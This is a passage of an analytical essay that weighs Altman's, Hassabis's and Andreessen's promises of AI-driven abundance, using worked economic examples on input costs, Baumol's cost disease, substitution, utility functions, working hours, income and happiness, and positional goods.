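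Altman mentions "good governance" only in brackets, but it covers most of the political problem. His plan is first to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as making sure that AI systems act towards what people "collectively really want over the long-term". The second step is to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country.

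In March 2026 Altman said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people cannot outwork a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI. "I don't think anyone knows what to do," he added. By early April OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and distribute the returns to American citizens (Fortune, 2026). The proposal is close to what Altman suggested in 2021 and gives "good governance" one specific meaning, though a legislature would have to pass it.

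Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls Altman's whole essay "basically wish fulfillment" in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He agrees that a world with superintelligence could be very good at granting wishes if people can still direct it. But he thinks Altman skips the hard part, which is getting to such a world safely and deciding what it should be like, and leaves these questions to "society".

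He also thinks the plan contradicts itself. Altman wants AI systems to pursue what people collectively want, but he also wants individual users to have a lot of freedom. Suppose a town wants quiet nights and one resident asks an AI to organise a midnight fireworks display. The AI cannot serve both. A defender could answer that Altman wants freedom only "within broad bounds society has to decide on", and that laws already settle conflicts like this one. That seems right for fireworks, but Altman does not say who would set the broader bounds or how.

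Mowshowitz also argues in Altman's defence that the world is not yet rich enough for some policies people may one day want, and that anyone who names painful trade-offs early will be attacked for no benefit. A richer society could discuss them later, with superintelligent help. The weakness of this defence is that it assumes ordinary people will still have influence by then. Mowshowitz expects a very rich world to treat its less fortunate members rather well, but he points out that nothing would force its elite to do so.

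James Pethokoukis, who shares Altman's hopes, begins *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* by reminding readers who favour growth and abundance that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer". Pethokoukis takes Altman's essay seriously as an attempt to inform and persuade, but asks whether its timeline is too optimistic and too short.

### Hassabis's radical abundance

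Hassabis expects abundance to come through scientific discovery. He looks for what he calls "root-node" problems, each of which opens up many others once solved.

Hassabis's main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and knowing the shape helps biologists work out what the protein does. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis says that fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 structures. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold then predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, and the company released them for free. About three million researchers now use them. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

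AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can make one kind of knowledge abundant. It can predict a protein structure in seconds, but a drug developed from that structure can still take years to test. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AlphaFold to look for drugs. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's cancer drugs were still in preclinical trials in February 2026, and that it hoped to begin trials in people by the end of the year.

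Hassabis's idea of "radical abundance" depends most on energy. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him to explain the term. If AI helped scientists achieve fusion power, the best possible batteries and new superconductors (materials that carry electricity without loss), he said, energy would cost "basically zero". Countries could then desalinate as much seawater as they liked, which would end water shortages. They could also split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, and cheap rockets would make asteroid mining possible, although he thought the infrastructure for that would take decades.

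Hassabis concludes that society would no longer be playing a zero-sum game over resources, in which one side can gain only what another loses. Two farmers who share a small well are in this position, because any water one takes is unavailable to the other. A desalination plant that supplied both would end their competition for water. Hassabis thinks this kind of scarcity is a major source of conflict and inequality.

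Perrigo objected that land is finite and that somebody would get rich from mining the asteroids. Abundance might therefore start a new struggle over who owns the plants and the mines. In reply, Hassabis limited his claim to resources, conceded that people would probably still want power, and said he expected the world to need a new political philosophy. He also admitted that he had not spent much time on how societies would share the wealth. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he still did not know whether the right institutions existed to share it.

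Hassabis's forecasts have stayed fairly cautious since then. In February 2026 he predicted "a kind of new renaissance" in 10 to 15 years. In July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the world "could even reach a point" where resources no longer limit human progress, and asked what economic models would help everyone to thrive after scarcity. He promises an end to shortages of things like water, fuel and metals, which would do much to meet everyone's needs, but he does not claim that AI would satisfy every desire.

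### How far cheap inputs can lower a price

Take a good that sells for $100, of which $60 pays for labour, $10 for energy and $30 for land and materials. If AI and robots cut the cost of labour by 99%, and new power sources do the same for energy, the new price is:

$0.60 + $0.10 + $30 = $30.70

The price has fallen by about 69%, but the good is still far from free. Further progress on labour and energy could save at most another 70 cents, because that is all they now cost together.

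| Fall in the cost of labour and energy | New price | Share that pays for land and materials |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 30% |
| 90% | $37 | 81% |
| 99% | $30.70 | 98% |
| 99.9% | $30.07 | almost 100% |

In general, the percentage fall in a product's price is the sum of each input's share of the cost multiplied by the percentage fall in that input's cost. The same rule applies to Hassabis's desalination plants. Energy makes up roughly a third to a half of the cost of desalinated seawater, and the rest goes on inputs such as membranes, pumps, buildings and repairs. Free energy alone would therefore make the water at most about 50% cheaper. Pipes would still be needed to carry it to villages in the hills.

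Altman could fairly reply that this calculation treats materials as if nobody had to produce them. Steel is expensive partly because miners, truck drivers and furnaces need wages and fuel, and he expects robots to run the entire supply chain. Suppose that $20 of the $30 pays for materials and $10 for land, and that $16 of the $20 is really for labour and energy at earlier stages. If that $16 also falls by 99%, the price becomes:

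$0.70 + $0.16 + $4 + $10 = $14.86

Now the price has fallen by 85%. The rest is $4 for ore and other raw materials in the ground and $10 for land, neither of which anyone's work produced. A shirt takes very little of either, so it could become almost free, but a flat in the middle of a city could not, because much of its price is the price of land.

Both calculations also assume that competition makes sellers pass on their savings.

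### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why theatres and orchestras kept running short of money while the rest of the economy grew richer. Their explanation, which economists now call Baumol's cost disease, is that rising productivity in some industries raises costs in others. A string quartet still needs four musicians, as it did in Beethoven's time, and they can't play a piece ten times faster. But their pay must rise enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work.

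Suppose a factory worker makes one lamp an hour, a barber gives one haircut an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. Ignoring other costs, a lamp and a haircut each cost $20. New machines then let the factory worker make ten lamps an hour, and competition for workers raises the wage to $200 an hour, so a lamp still costs $20. Barbers work no faster than before, but they would leave the trade unless they also earned $200 an hour, so a haircut now costs $200, the price of ten lamps instead of one.

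"Disease" is a misleading word for this, because everybody in the example can buy as many haircuts as before and ten times as many lamps. But haircuts will take up more and more of their spending, and anyone whose income has not kept up will struggle to afford one.

In 2021, Altman noted that televisions and computers had become cheaper in the United States while healthcare and higher education had become much more expensive. The cost disease helps explain this pattern, because the productivity of doctors and teachers has grown much more slowly than that of chip factories. Altman's remedy is AI that can diagnose illness and teach. If people accept it, these services would start to become cheaper, as televisions and computers did, and the cost disease would affect only services in which customers insist on a human being.

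Full automation could even reverse this rise. The barber's price rises only because factories compete for workers. If robots make all the lamps, no factory will offer the barber $200 an hour, and haircuts could become very cheap because barbers would have no other jobs to take. A generous universal income would push the price back up, since people who can live well without working will want more money to cut hair.

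### When one scarce input holds back the rest

The calculations for the $100 good kept its mix of inputs fixed. In practice, producers use more of an input when it becomes cheap and less of those that stay expensive. A builder with nearly free labour can put up taller buildings on less land, and use many more robot-hours to sort scrap instead of buying new metal.

Economists measure how easily producers can substitute one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Producers switch easily if σ is 2, but if σ is 0 the proportions are fixed, as with a bicycle, which needs two wheels however cheap frames become.

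Treat labour and energy as one input that makes up 70% of the cost and becomes 99% cheaper, while the price of land and materials stays the same. In the standard model, where σ is constant, the new price of the $100 good is:

100 × (0.7 × 0.01^(1−σ) + 0.3)^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1, this formula would divide by zero, and the price is 100 × 0.01^0.7 instead.

| σ | New price | Share that pays for land and materials |
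|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | $30.70 | 98% |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | $13.69 | 81% |
| 1 | $3.98 | 30% |
| 2 (easy substitution) | $1.42 | 0.4% |

The good becomes much cheaper in every row. But whenever σ is below 1, a growing share of what people spend goes to whoever owns the scarce input, and the price comes to depend almost entirely on that input.

Poor substitution also limits the output of a whole economy. If σ is 0.5, and land and materials are fixed in supply and start with a 30% share of costs, unlimited labour and energy could raise output to at most about 3.3 times its starting level (1 ÷ 0.3). If σ is 1 or more, the model sets no such limit. Altman's claim that intelligence and energy would give people "anything else" therefore depends on how well they can substitute for other inputs, which varies from one good to another.

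OpenAI has also run into bottlenecks. When Cowen asked why companies don't make more GPUs, Altman answered that "we need to make more electrons", meaning electricity. The company has also formed a partnership with construction unions because it needs skilled workers to build data centres.

Defenders of abundance can reasonably reply that research can change σ. An engineer who works out how to replace copper wire with aluminium makes copper less of a bottleneck. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. Engineers might then quickly find many such substitutes, including the new materials Hassabis hopes for. This makes it risky to bet that any particular metal or fuel will stay scarce. The reply is weaker when people want one particular thing, such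 as a house on the street where they grew up, because they would not accept a substitute.

### How far prices have moved

Altman estimates in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He contrasts this with Moore's law, which he states as a halving every 18 months. His evidence is that the price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold fall each year would have cut the price only about 20-fold in that time. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI cut the price of another model, o3, by 80% in 2025.

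These figures describe the price of a fixed level of ability. Companies may still pay a great deal for the best AI available, even if last year's level becomes too cheap to meter. In the same essay, Altman writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed. If one step takes ten times the resources, and a given level becomes ten times cheaper each year, a customer with a fixed budget can move up one step a year.

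Energy, by contrast, has not become cheaper. American households paid about 13 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2020 and about 17 cents in 2025, a rise of roughly 30%, somewhat more than general inflation. Solar panels had become about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, but household bills also cover power lines, repairs and the plants that run at night, so cheaper panels lower them much less than one might expect.

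AI adds to the demand for power. Altman complained in March 2026 that data centres "are getting blamed" for higher electricity prices. He expects natural gas to ease the shortage in the short term, and fusion and solar to dominate later. Hassabis says in eWeek's *Google's Hassabis* that what AI gives back will "far outweigh" the energy it uses, even counting only its help with the climate. He may be right over several decades, but households have to pay for their electricity in the meantime.

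Cheap AI also doesn't yet make every kind of labour cheap. In 2025 Altman thought robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Until they do, AI mostly lowers the cost of desk work. Suppose desk work accounts for $20 of the $60 of labour in the $100 good, and that it becomes 99% cheaper while energy becomes 30% more expensive. The good then costs about $83, made up of $40 for manual work, 20 cents for desk work, $13 for energy and $30 for land and materials.

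## Marc Andreessen: wants without limit

Marc Andreessen cofounded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that invests heavily in AI. He agrees with Altman that people will keep finding new things to want, and he bases his economic case for AI on that belief. Musk predicts that machines will satisfy every human desire and make jobs optional, but Andreessen thinks people will always have work because desire has no end.

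### The argument for endless work

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen attacks the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work done by machines leaves less for people. He argues that new technology lets firms produce more from fewer inputs, which lowers prices. Customers can then spend more on other things, and the firms that make those things hire the workers machines displaced.

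Suppose a household spends $100 a week on food and clothes, and machines cut the bill to $40. The household might spend the other $60 on guitar lessons, and a former mill worker might become the teacher. But if the household already has everything it wants, it will save the $60 or earn $60 less, and nobody will hire the mill worker. Andreessen's argument therefore depends on people always wanting something more. He quotes a remark he attributes to the economist Milton Friedman, "Human wants and needs are endless", and accepts that markets and technology bring people closer to having everything they could want "but never all the way there".

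He applies the same reasoning to AI that can replace all existing human labour. He argues that prices would fall almost to zero, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would start new industries and employ as many people and AI systems as they could. If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. But each round depends on employers choosing people for the new work, even though AI could do it too.

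Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published annotations to Andreessen's essay, finds the argument about jobs effective in places. But he objects that technology clearly destroys jobs, since few people tend looms any more, and says Andreessen can only mean that it makes other jobs possible. Jacobs then asks whether the new jobs are as satisfying as the old ones, a question Andreessen doesn't discuss.

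Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen made the claim stronger. He now calls wants "infinite" and concludes that demand is infinite and job growth "can continue forever". Yet he also wants to "make everything we want and need abundant". If intelligence and energy become too cheap to meter, he expects physical goods to become as cheap as pencils, which people lend without caring whether they get them back.

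Infinite wants and abundance of everything wanted seem to contradict each other, but Andreessen mostly avoids the contradiction by measuring abundance by falling prices. A price can fall every year without anyone ever having all they want. He also denies being a utopian. For things that factories can copy, his promise is close to the any-good reading, and he illustrates it with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a man on the street corner drink the same Coke.

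Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. This is a strong point about who gained from past inventions, but Nordhaus studied an economy in which most customers earned wages.

### What Andreessen and his firm have said since

Andreessen was more careful in *Marc Andreessen* (2026), an episode of Lenny's Podcast released in January. He expected AI's effects to be incremental, because licensing rules, unions and professional cartels slow change. He said ChatGPT may be a better doctor than the one most people have, but it cannot get a licence to practise. Even if AI tripled productivity growth, he said, jobs would turn over only about as fast as they did between 1870 and 1930, a period he described as full of opportunity. He thought mass job loss would require productivity growth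 of 10% to 50% a year.

If growth did become that fast, he argued, something that costs $100 today would cost $10 and later $1, which he compared to "a giant raise" for everybody. If some people still could not find work, a safety net would be much cheaper because the prices of healthcare, housing and education would have collapsed. In 2023 he had written that technology never destroys jobs and that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". His new argument no longer requires that there always be enough jobs, but it does require housing to become cheap, which is hard where the price is mostly land.

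He also argued that people will have work because falling birth rates and immigration will make workers scarce. This could be true whether or not wants are endless. It also fits poorly with the manifesto, in which he hopes abundance will raise the population to 50 billion.

His colleague David George returned to the original argument in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026). Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017. Farm output almost tripled over that time, and the workers moved into factories, shops, hospitals and offices. American travel agencies now employ half as many people as in 2000, but pay there has risen from 87% of the average to 99%. George says the prediction of a job apocalypse holds only if human wants stop growing just as intelligence gets cheap.

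In a footnote, though, George concedes that demand for some goods runs out. A person wants only so many smartphones, and a third car is probably too many for one household. He thinks it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking has reached such a limit, given how much remains to be done in biotechnology, space and robotics. He is probably right, but a research laboratory could have unlimited demand for thinking and still buy all of it from AI.

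Andreessen's firm, a16z, profits if others believe this. In August 2026 it announced a $1.1 billion fund for chips, data centres and other AI infrastructure. a16z's *The Machine Age Fund* describes AI as the strongest tool yet for "bestowing abundance".

### The conflict over wants

Musk and Andreessen both promise abundance from AI, but they make opposite assumptions about human wants. Musk predicts that AI will satisfy every desire, which no amount of output can do if wants are endless. Andreessen argues that work will never run out because people always want more. His argument fails if wants have a limit, because people would eventually stop spending what they save on new things. No one can therefore consistently promise the public both that AI will give them everything they want and that their endless wants will always leave them jobs.

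Vinod Khosla avoids the conflict. On the website of his firm, Khosla Ventures, he imagines an economy in which most jobs have gone and redistribution gives everyone "enough income for their needs". He doesn't have to offer a theory of desire, because he promises only what the needs reading does, with a higher minimum than today's.

Musk and Andreessen could also both be wrong, because endless wants do not guarantee endless work for humans. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell about robots that build themselves and work at zero marginal cost. Labour now receives about two-thirds of national income, but it would then receive nothing, because humans could not compete with free labour. The article doubts that this problem needs solving now, but if such robots are possible, people could keep wanting more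 and hire only machines to provide it.

In his manifesto, Andreessen answers with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. Suppose a robot can make 100 lamps or give 20 haircuts in an hour, while a person can make one lamp or give one haircut. The robot makes five fewer lamps for each haircut it gives, while the person makes only one fewer, so it makes sense to let people cut hair.

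Now suppose robots become plentiful and rent for $1 an hour. A lamp costs a cent, a haircut costs 5 cents, and a barber earns 5 cents an hour. That still buys five lamps, more than the barber could have made in the time, so the principle protects the barber's income measured in lamps. But if the landlord can lease the same ground to a robot workshop and keeps the barber's rent at $500 a month, the barber has to work 10,000 hours to pay it, and a month has only about 730. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person has something useful to do, but the pay may not cover a place to live.

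### Two ways to reconcile the claims

One possible reconciliation is that machines can meet every particular want, but new ones keep arising. Whether this counts as satisfying people depends on how fast the machines work. In a steady state, the average number of unmet wants is:

unmet wants = new wants per day × average days each one waits

Little's law, which engineers use for queues, implies that the average number of unmet wants equals the rate at which new wants arise multiplied by the time each takes to satisfy. If a woman thinks of three new things a day and each takes ten days to arrive, she has about 30 unmet wants at any time. If each takes an hour, the average falls to 0.125. She still keeps wanting new things, as Andreessen says, but most of the time she has no unmet wants, which is close to what Musk says.

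This works for products such as socks and spreadsheets. It fails for wants that nobody can meet, as when two people each want to outrank the other. It also doesn't support Andreessen's conclusion about jobs, because only a machine could meet most wants within the hour.

Another way to reconcile these views is that people get enough of any one good fairly soon but never tire of variety. George suggests this when he writes that people who pay less for food spend more on housing, health, travel, pets, beauty and longevity. Economists can test the idea with Engel curves, which show how spending on a good changes with household income. The curves are named after Ernst Engel, a Prussian statistician who observed in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food.

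The pattern has held up well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that American families spent 42.5% of their budgets on food in 1901 and 13.1% in 2002–03, while the share for housing rose from 23.3% to 32.8%. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the poorest fifth of households spent about $5,300 on food in 2023, a third of their after-tax income, and the richest fifth spent about $17,000, or 8%. The richest fifth had roughly 13 times the income but spent only about three times as much on food, and some of the extra spending reflects larger households and restaurant meals.

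These figures show that people approach saturation in food, at least by weight and calories. They do not show saturation in general, because people spent the money on other things. *Hierarchic Demand and the Engel Curve for Variety* (L. F. Jackson, 1984) found that richer American households also bought more kinds of goods, as the variety explanation predicts.

Even people who want variety have only so many hours a day to enjoy it. Someone awake for 16 hours can watch at most eight two-hour films, however many are available. The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) that rich people run short of time to enjoy what they buy. They can still spend more on each hour, for example by replacing a film at home with a private concert, and AI that extended healthy life would give them more hours. Time limits how many things a person can use, but it sets no obvious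 limit on how good or expensive those things can become.

### What further growth is worth

"Endless" can mean that people always prefer more, or that more always makes a worthwhile difference. Economists keep these apart with utility functions, which assign a number to how well off a person is at each level of consumption. Write c for yearly consumption and U for utility, and compare two functions:

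- Logarithmic utility: U = log₁₀ c
- Utility with a ceiling: U = −1/c

Under logarithmic utility, every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount of utility. Going from $10,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million. Utility has no ceiling, but each further gain of that size requires ten times as much extra consumption as the last.

Under the other function, utility is always negative and approaches a ceiling of zero as consumption (c) grows. The distance to that ceiling is 1/c, so a tenfold increase in consumption closes 90% of it.

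| Yearly consumption | Gain since $10,000, logarithmic | Share of the distance to the ceiling covered since $10,000, for −1/c |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| $100,000 | 1 | 90% |
| $1 million | 2 | 99% |
| $10 million | 3 | 99.9% |

More is always better in both columns, so Andreessen's claim that wants never end is true under both functions. But the two have very different implications for AI. If utility is logarithmic, raising everyone from $100,000 to $1 million would be worth as much to each person as the rise from $10,000 to $100,000. If it has the form −1/c, everything beyond $100,000, including any castle or starship, is worth at most a ninth as much as that first rise.

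The functions also have different implications for distribution. An extra dollar is worth 1/c under logarithmic utility (leaving out a constant) and 1/c² under the function with a ceiling. A dollar therefore does 10 times as much good for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $100,000 under logarithmic utility, and 100 times as much with a ceiling. The closer rich people are to a ceiling, the more of the benefit of abundance comes from getting it to people who have little.

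Gambles can show which utility function is right, but choices between certain outcomes can't, because a person with either function always takes the larger amount. Suppose a woman who consumes $100,000 a year is offered a coin toss that would set her annual consumption for life, with tails cutting it to $50,000. With logarithmic utility, she accepts if heads raises it above $200,000. With −1/c, she refuses however much heads offers, because tails would double her distance from the utility ceiling and heads could at best remove it.

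Robert Barsky and colleagues (1997), in *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, put a similar question to more than 11,000 Americans, mostly in their fifties. About 65% said they would turn down a job with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by a fifth. Someone whose utility is −1/c would take that job, so these answers suggest that people's utility approaches a ceiling even faster. But the gamble was hypothetical, and people near retirement may refuse it because they have a mortgage to pay, which would be weak evidence of how much they would enjoy a fortune.

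### Working hours since 1930

If wants were levelling off, people should respond to higher pay by working less, as Keynes predicted. The two utility functions give surprisingly different forecasts here. Suppose that a worker earns a wage w, works h hours, spends everything they earn, and dislikes each hour of work equally, by an amount b. The best number of hours is then:

- With logarithmic utility (using the natural logarithm): h = 1/b
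- With −1/c: h = 1/√(b × w)

In the logarithmic case, the wage doesn't affect the hours worked. Higher pay makes each hour more rewarding but also reduces the worker's need for money, and the effects cancel. With −1/c, a fourfold wage halves the hours. If wages rise eightfold, the top of the range Keynes gave for living standards, a 48-hour week falls to 17 hours, close to the 15 he mentioned.

Real income per person in the United States has risen within Keynes's range of four to eight times. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that workers in the United States, Britain and Germany each averaged about 2,300 hours in 1929. In 2023, according to OECD figures that include part-time workers, they averaged about 1,800 hours in the United States, 1,520 in Britain and 1,340 in Germany. Hours fell by about 22%, 34% and 42% respectively, whereas a 15-hour week would have required a fall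 of roughly 70%.

George writes that "of course Keynes was wrong", because people found new things to do with their time. But working hours have fallen a lot, and in Germany the decline is more than halfway to what Keynes expected. Annual hours per worker also understate the gain in leisure, because people now spend more years in education and retirement. More than half of American men over 65 were in the workforce in 1930, compared with about a quarter now. People seem to have taken most of their gains as goods and the rest as free time, which fits a curve somewhere between the two functions.

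Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, says instead in his reply to George that hours stayed long because the new wealth was not shared, and that it was never possible to survive on 15 hours' work a week. He is partly right. The median American wage was about $24 an hour in 2024, so 15 hours a week would bring in about $18,000 a year. That is slightly above the official poverty line for someone living alone and below it for a parent with one child. People in that position work full time because they need the money, so their hours are weak evidence about whether wants are endless. The explanation is weaker for surgeons and lawyers, who could live well on half their income and mostly still work full time.

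*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) reports some direct evidence from an experiment that Altman helped to fund. For three years, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The people with the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week and had more leisure, so they used some of the money to buy free time, but far less than they could have. Since the payments were temporary and the recipients poor, the result is a weak guide to the effects of a lifelong universal high income.

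### Income and satisfaction

Surveys of well-being offer a more direct test of whether more money stops helping above some level of income. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, looked for such a level in several datasets, including the Gallup World Poll, which asks people in more than 150 countries to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. They compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within the same country, and tried several definitions of "basic needs". Satisfaction rose roughly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was no flatter among the rich. They concluded that "If there is a satiation point, we are yet to reach it."

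The line cannot rise forever, because the ladder has a top. Angus Deaton (2008) compared countries in the same poll and found that people placed themselves roughly two steps higher where income was ten times as high. At that rate, someone who answers 7 would reach 10 with about 30 times their present income. If people then became much richer still, either the line would flatten or, as Andreessen would predict, they would start to imagine a better life at the top of the ladder.

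Researchers disagreed for longer about everyday happiness. Daniel Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' daily emotional well-being stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, collected more than 1.7 million answers, and found no such plateau.

The two sides then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral party. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that the plateau existed only among the least happy fifth or so, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. Happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income for people in the middle, and rose even faster above $100,000 for the happiest 30%. Their explanation for the unhappy group is that money relieves some kinds of misery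 but not others, such as heartbreak or bereavement. This limits what abundance could do, however much output increased.

The gains are also small. A fourfold difference in income was associated with a difference in mood about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends, and less than a third as large as the effect of a headache.

Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, added surveys of millionaires, who rated their life satisfaction at about 5.5 to 6 out of 7, against about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. The gap between the wealthy and the middle group was nearly three times the gap between the middle group and people on low incomes. This is hard to reconcile with −1/c, which implies that if a low income is $25,000 and a middle one $100,000, everything beyond $100,000 adds at most a third of what the rise to it added. But the millionaires still averaged below 7, so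 the surveys are poor evidence that wealth satisfies every desire.

These are comparisons between different people, and cheerful people may simply earn more. Lotteries help with this problem because chance decides who wins. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. People who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than those who won little, and the effect had not faded. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

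Musk and Andreessen, however, expect everyone to get richer together, whereas a lottery winner gets richer than the neighbours. The economist Richard Easterlin has argued since 1974 that people gain much less happiness when everyone's income rises than when only their own does. American income per person has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but the share of Americans who call themselves very happy has not risen. Stevenson and Wolfers reply that satisfaction did rise with growth in many other countries, and that the United States is an exception, perhaps because so much of the gain went to people who were already rich. If Easterlin is right, the logarithmic curve overstates how much growth would raise a whole population's happiness, either because people get used to what they have or because part of what they want is to have more than others.

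## Status and human attention: goods that depend on other people

Everyone in a town can become richer than their grandparents, but they cannot all move up the town's income ranking. Suppose that 100 residents care only about their income rank. Their average rank is 50.5, and it stays 50.5 if robots multiply every income by ten. An AI could raise one resident's rank only by lowering someone else's.

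More output therefore cannot satisfy everyone's desire for rank, however cheap it becomes. How much this matters for the promise of abundance depends on how many desires are like this one and whether people would accept substitutes.

### Hirsch and the goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. In *What is a positional good?*, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs a definition from Hirsch's examples. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. This covers more than goods whose value depends on comparison with what others have. A woman who loves a quiet lake may not care whether her neighbours have one too, but the number of quiet lakes is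 limited.

Some of these goods are physically limited, since nobody can paint another Rembrandt. Others get worse as more people have them. A status symbol stops conferring status when everyone owns one, and a little-known beach loses its appeal once enough tourists find it, even if the sand stays as clean as before.

Economic growth does not loosen these limits, so people compete harder for the same goods as they get richer. If nothing restricts access, the good becomes crowded. For example, families move to the edge of a city to be near the countryside, and then the next suburb cuts them off from it. If owners sell access, the good goes to the highest bidders. Hirsch thought employers would keep raising the qualifications they ask for in senior jobs.

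A free AI tutor could help more people qualify for a job without creating more jobs. Suppose that 30 people apply for three senior jobs, and the tutor gets all 30 through a degree that only five used to have. Employers who used the degree to choose between applicants now ask for a second one, so the applicants study for two more years without improving their chances on average. The extra study has some value if it makes them better at the job or if they enjoy it, but only three of them can be hired.

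Hirsch called this kind of competition a zero-sum game. Tyssedal points out that this is only roughly right when supply is nearly fixed, because a suburb can usually take a few more houses without becoming less pleasant. Hirsch worried more that the competition would make people worse off overall, since they spend money and effort on it and give up leisure.

### Frank's arms race

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, describes contests for status as arms races. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, he argues that spending to get ahead, like pollution, imposes tangible economic costs on other people as well as causing bad feelings.

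Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for a job worth $2,000 more to each of them than their next-best option. Each can wear a $200 suit or a $1,000 suit to the interview. The better-dressed candidate gets the job, and if they are equally well dressed, each has an even chance. The table gives the average gain for each after paying for the suit.

| | Ben buys the $200 suit | Ben buys the $1,000 suit |
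|---|---|---|
| Ana buys the $200 suit | Ana $800, Ben $800 | Ana −$200, Ben $1,000 |
| Ana buys the $1,000 suit | Ana $1,000, Ben −$200 | Ana $0, Ben $0 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gains $200 by choosing the expensive suit, and the same is true for Ben. So both buy it, and each spends $800 more but still has an even chance of the job.

Frank proposes a remedy modelled on the charges governments impose on polluters. A tax of $201 on the expensive suit would be enough here, because each candidate gains only $200 by upgrading. Both would then buy the cheap suit and pay no tax.

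Abundance would also end this waste. If robots made the better suit for $5, Ana and Ben could both wear it and keep nearly all their money. But there would still be only one job, so they would have a reason to look for another way to stand out. A universal high income would let them spend much more on finding it.

Frank (2005) suggests an evolutionary reason why people care about relative resources. There was some food even in the worst famines, and it went to those who had more resources than others. This is plausible but hard to test. If it is true, people may go on caring about rank long after machines have removed any danger of famine.

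### How much people care about relative standing

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, the respondent earns $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead of others.

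The answers depended heavily on the good. Concern for relative standing was strongest for attractiveness and for praise from a supervisor, and strong for intelligence. It was weakest for vacation time, where only about a fifth preferred having two weeks when others had one over having four weeks when others had eight. In a follow-up survey in 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found health and safety among the least positional goods, according to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that collects such studies. These results are hopeful for the needs reading of abundance, because most people seem to want health for its own sake, and one person's recovery does not make another's worth less.

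In a version of the survey quoted on Overcoming Bias, 33% chose to be ahead of others at $50,000 rather than behind them at $100,000. When all the incomes were four times as high, 48% chose to be ahead. If people do care more about rank as they get richer, abundance would make the problem worse, but answers about imaginary salaries are weak evidence that they do.

Researchers who repeated the 1998 design in France got mostly similar results. The University of Vermont says Solnick's later work suggests that Americans would like to be "just ahead of the Joneses". Even this modest wish can't be met for everyone if their neighbors share it.

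In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) studied whether people want to be richer than others or only to look richer. They gave 4,934 Americans pairs of situations that differed in the person's own income, the average income in the country, and what others believed the person earned. To discourage people from giving modest answers for show, they asked some participants to predict what most others would choose, and paid them for being right.

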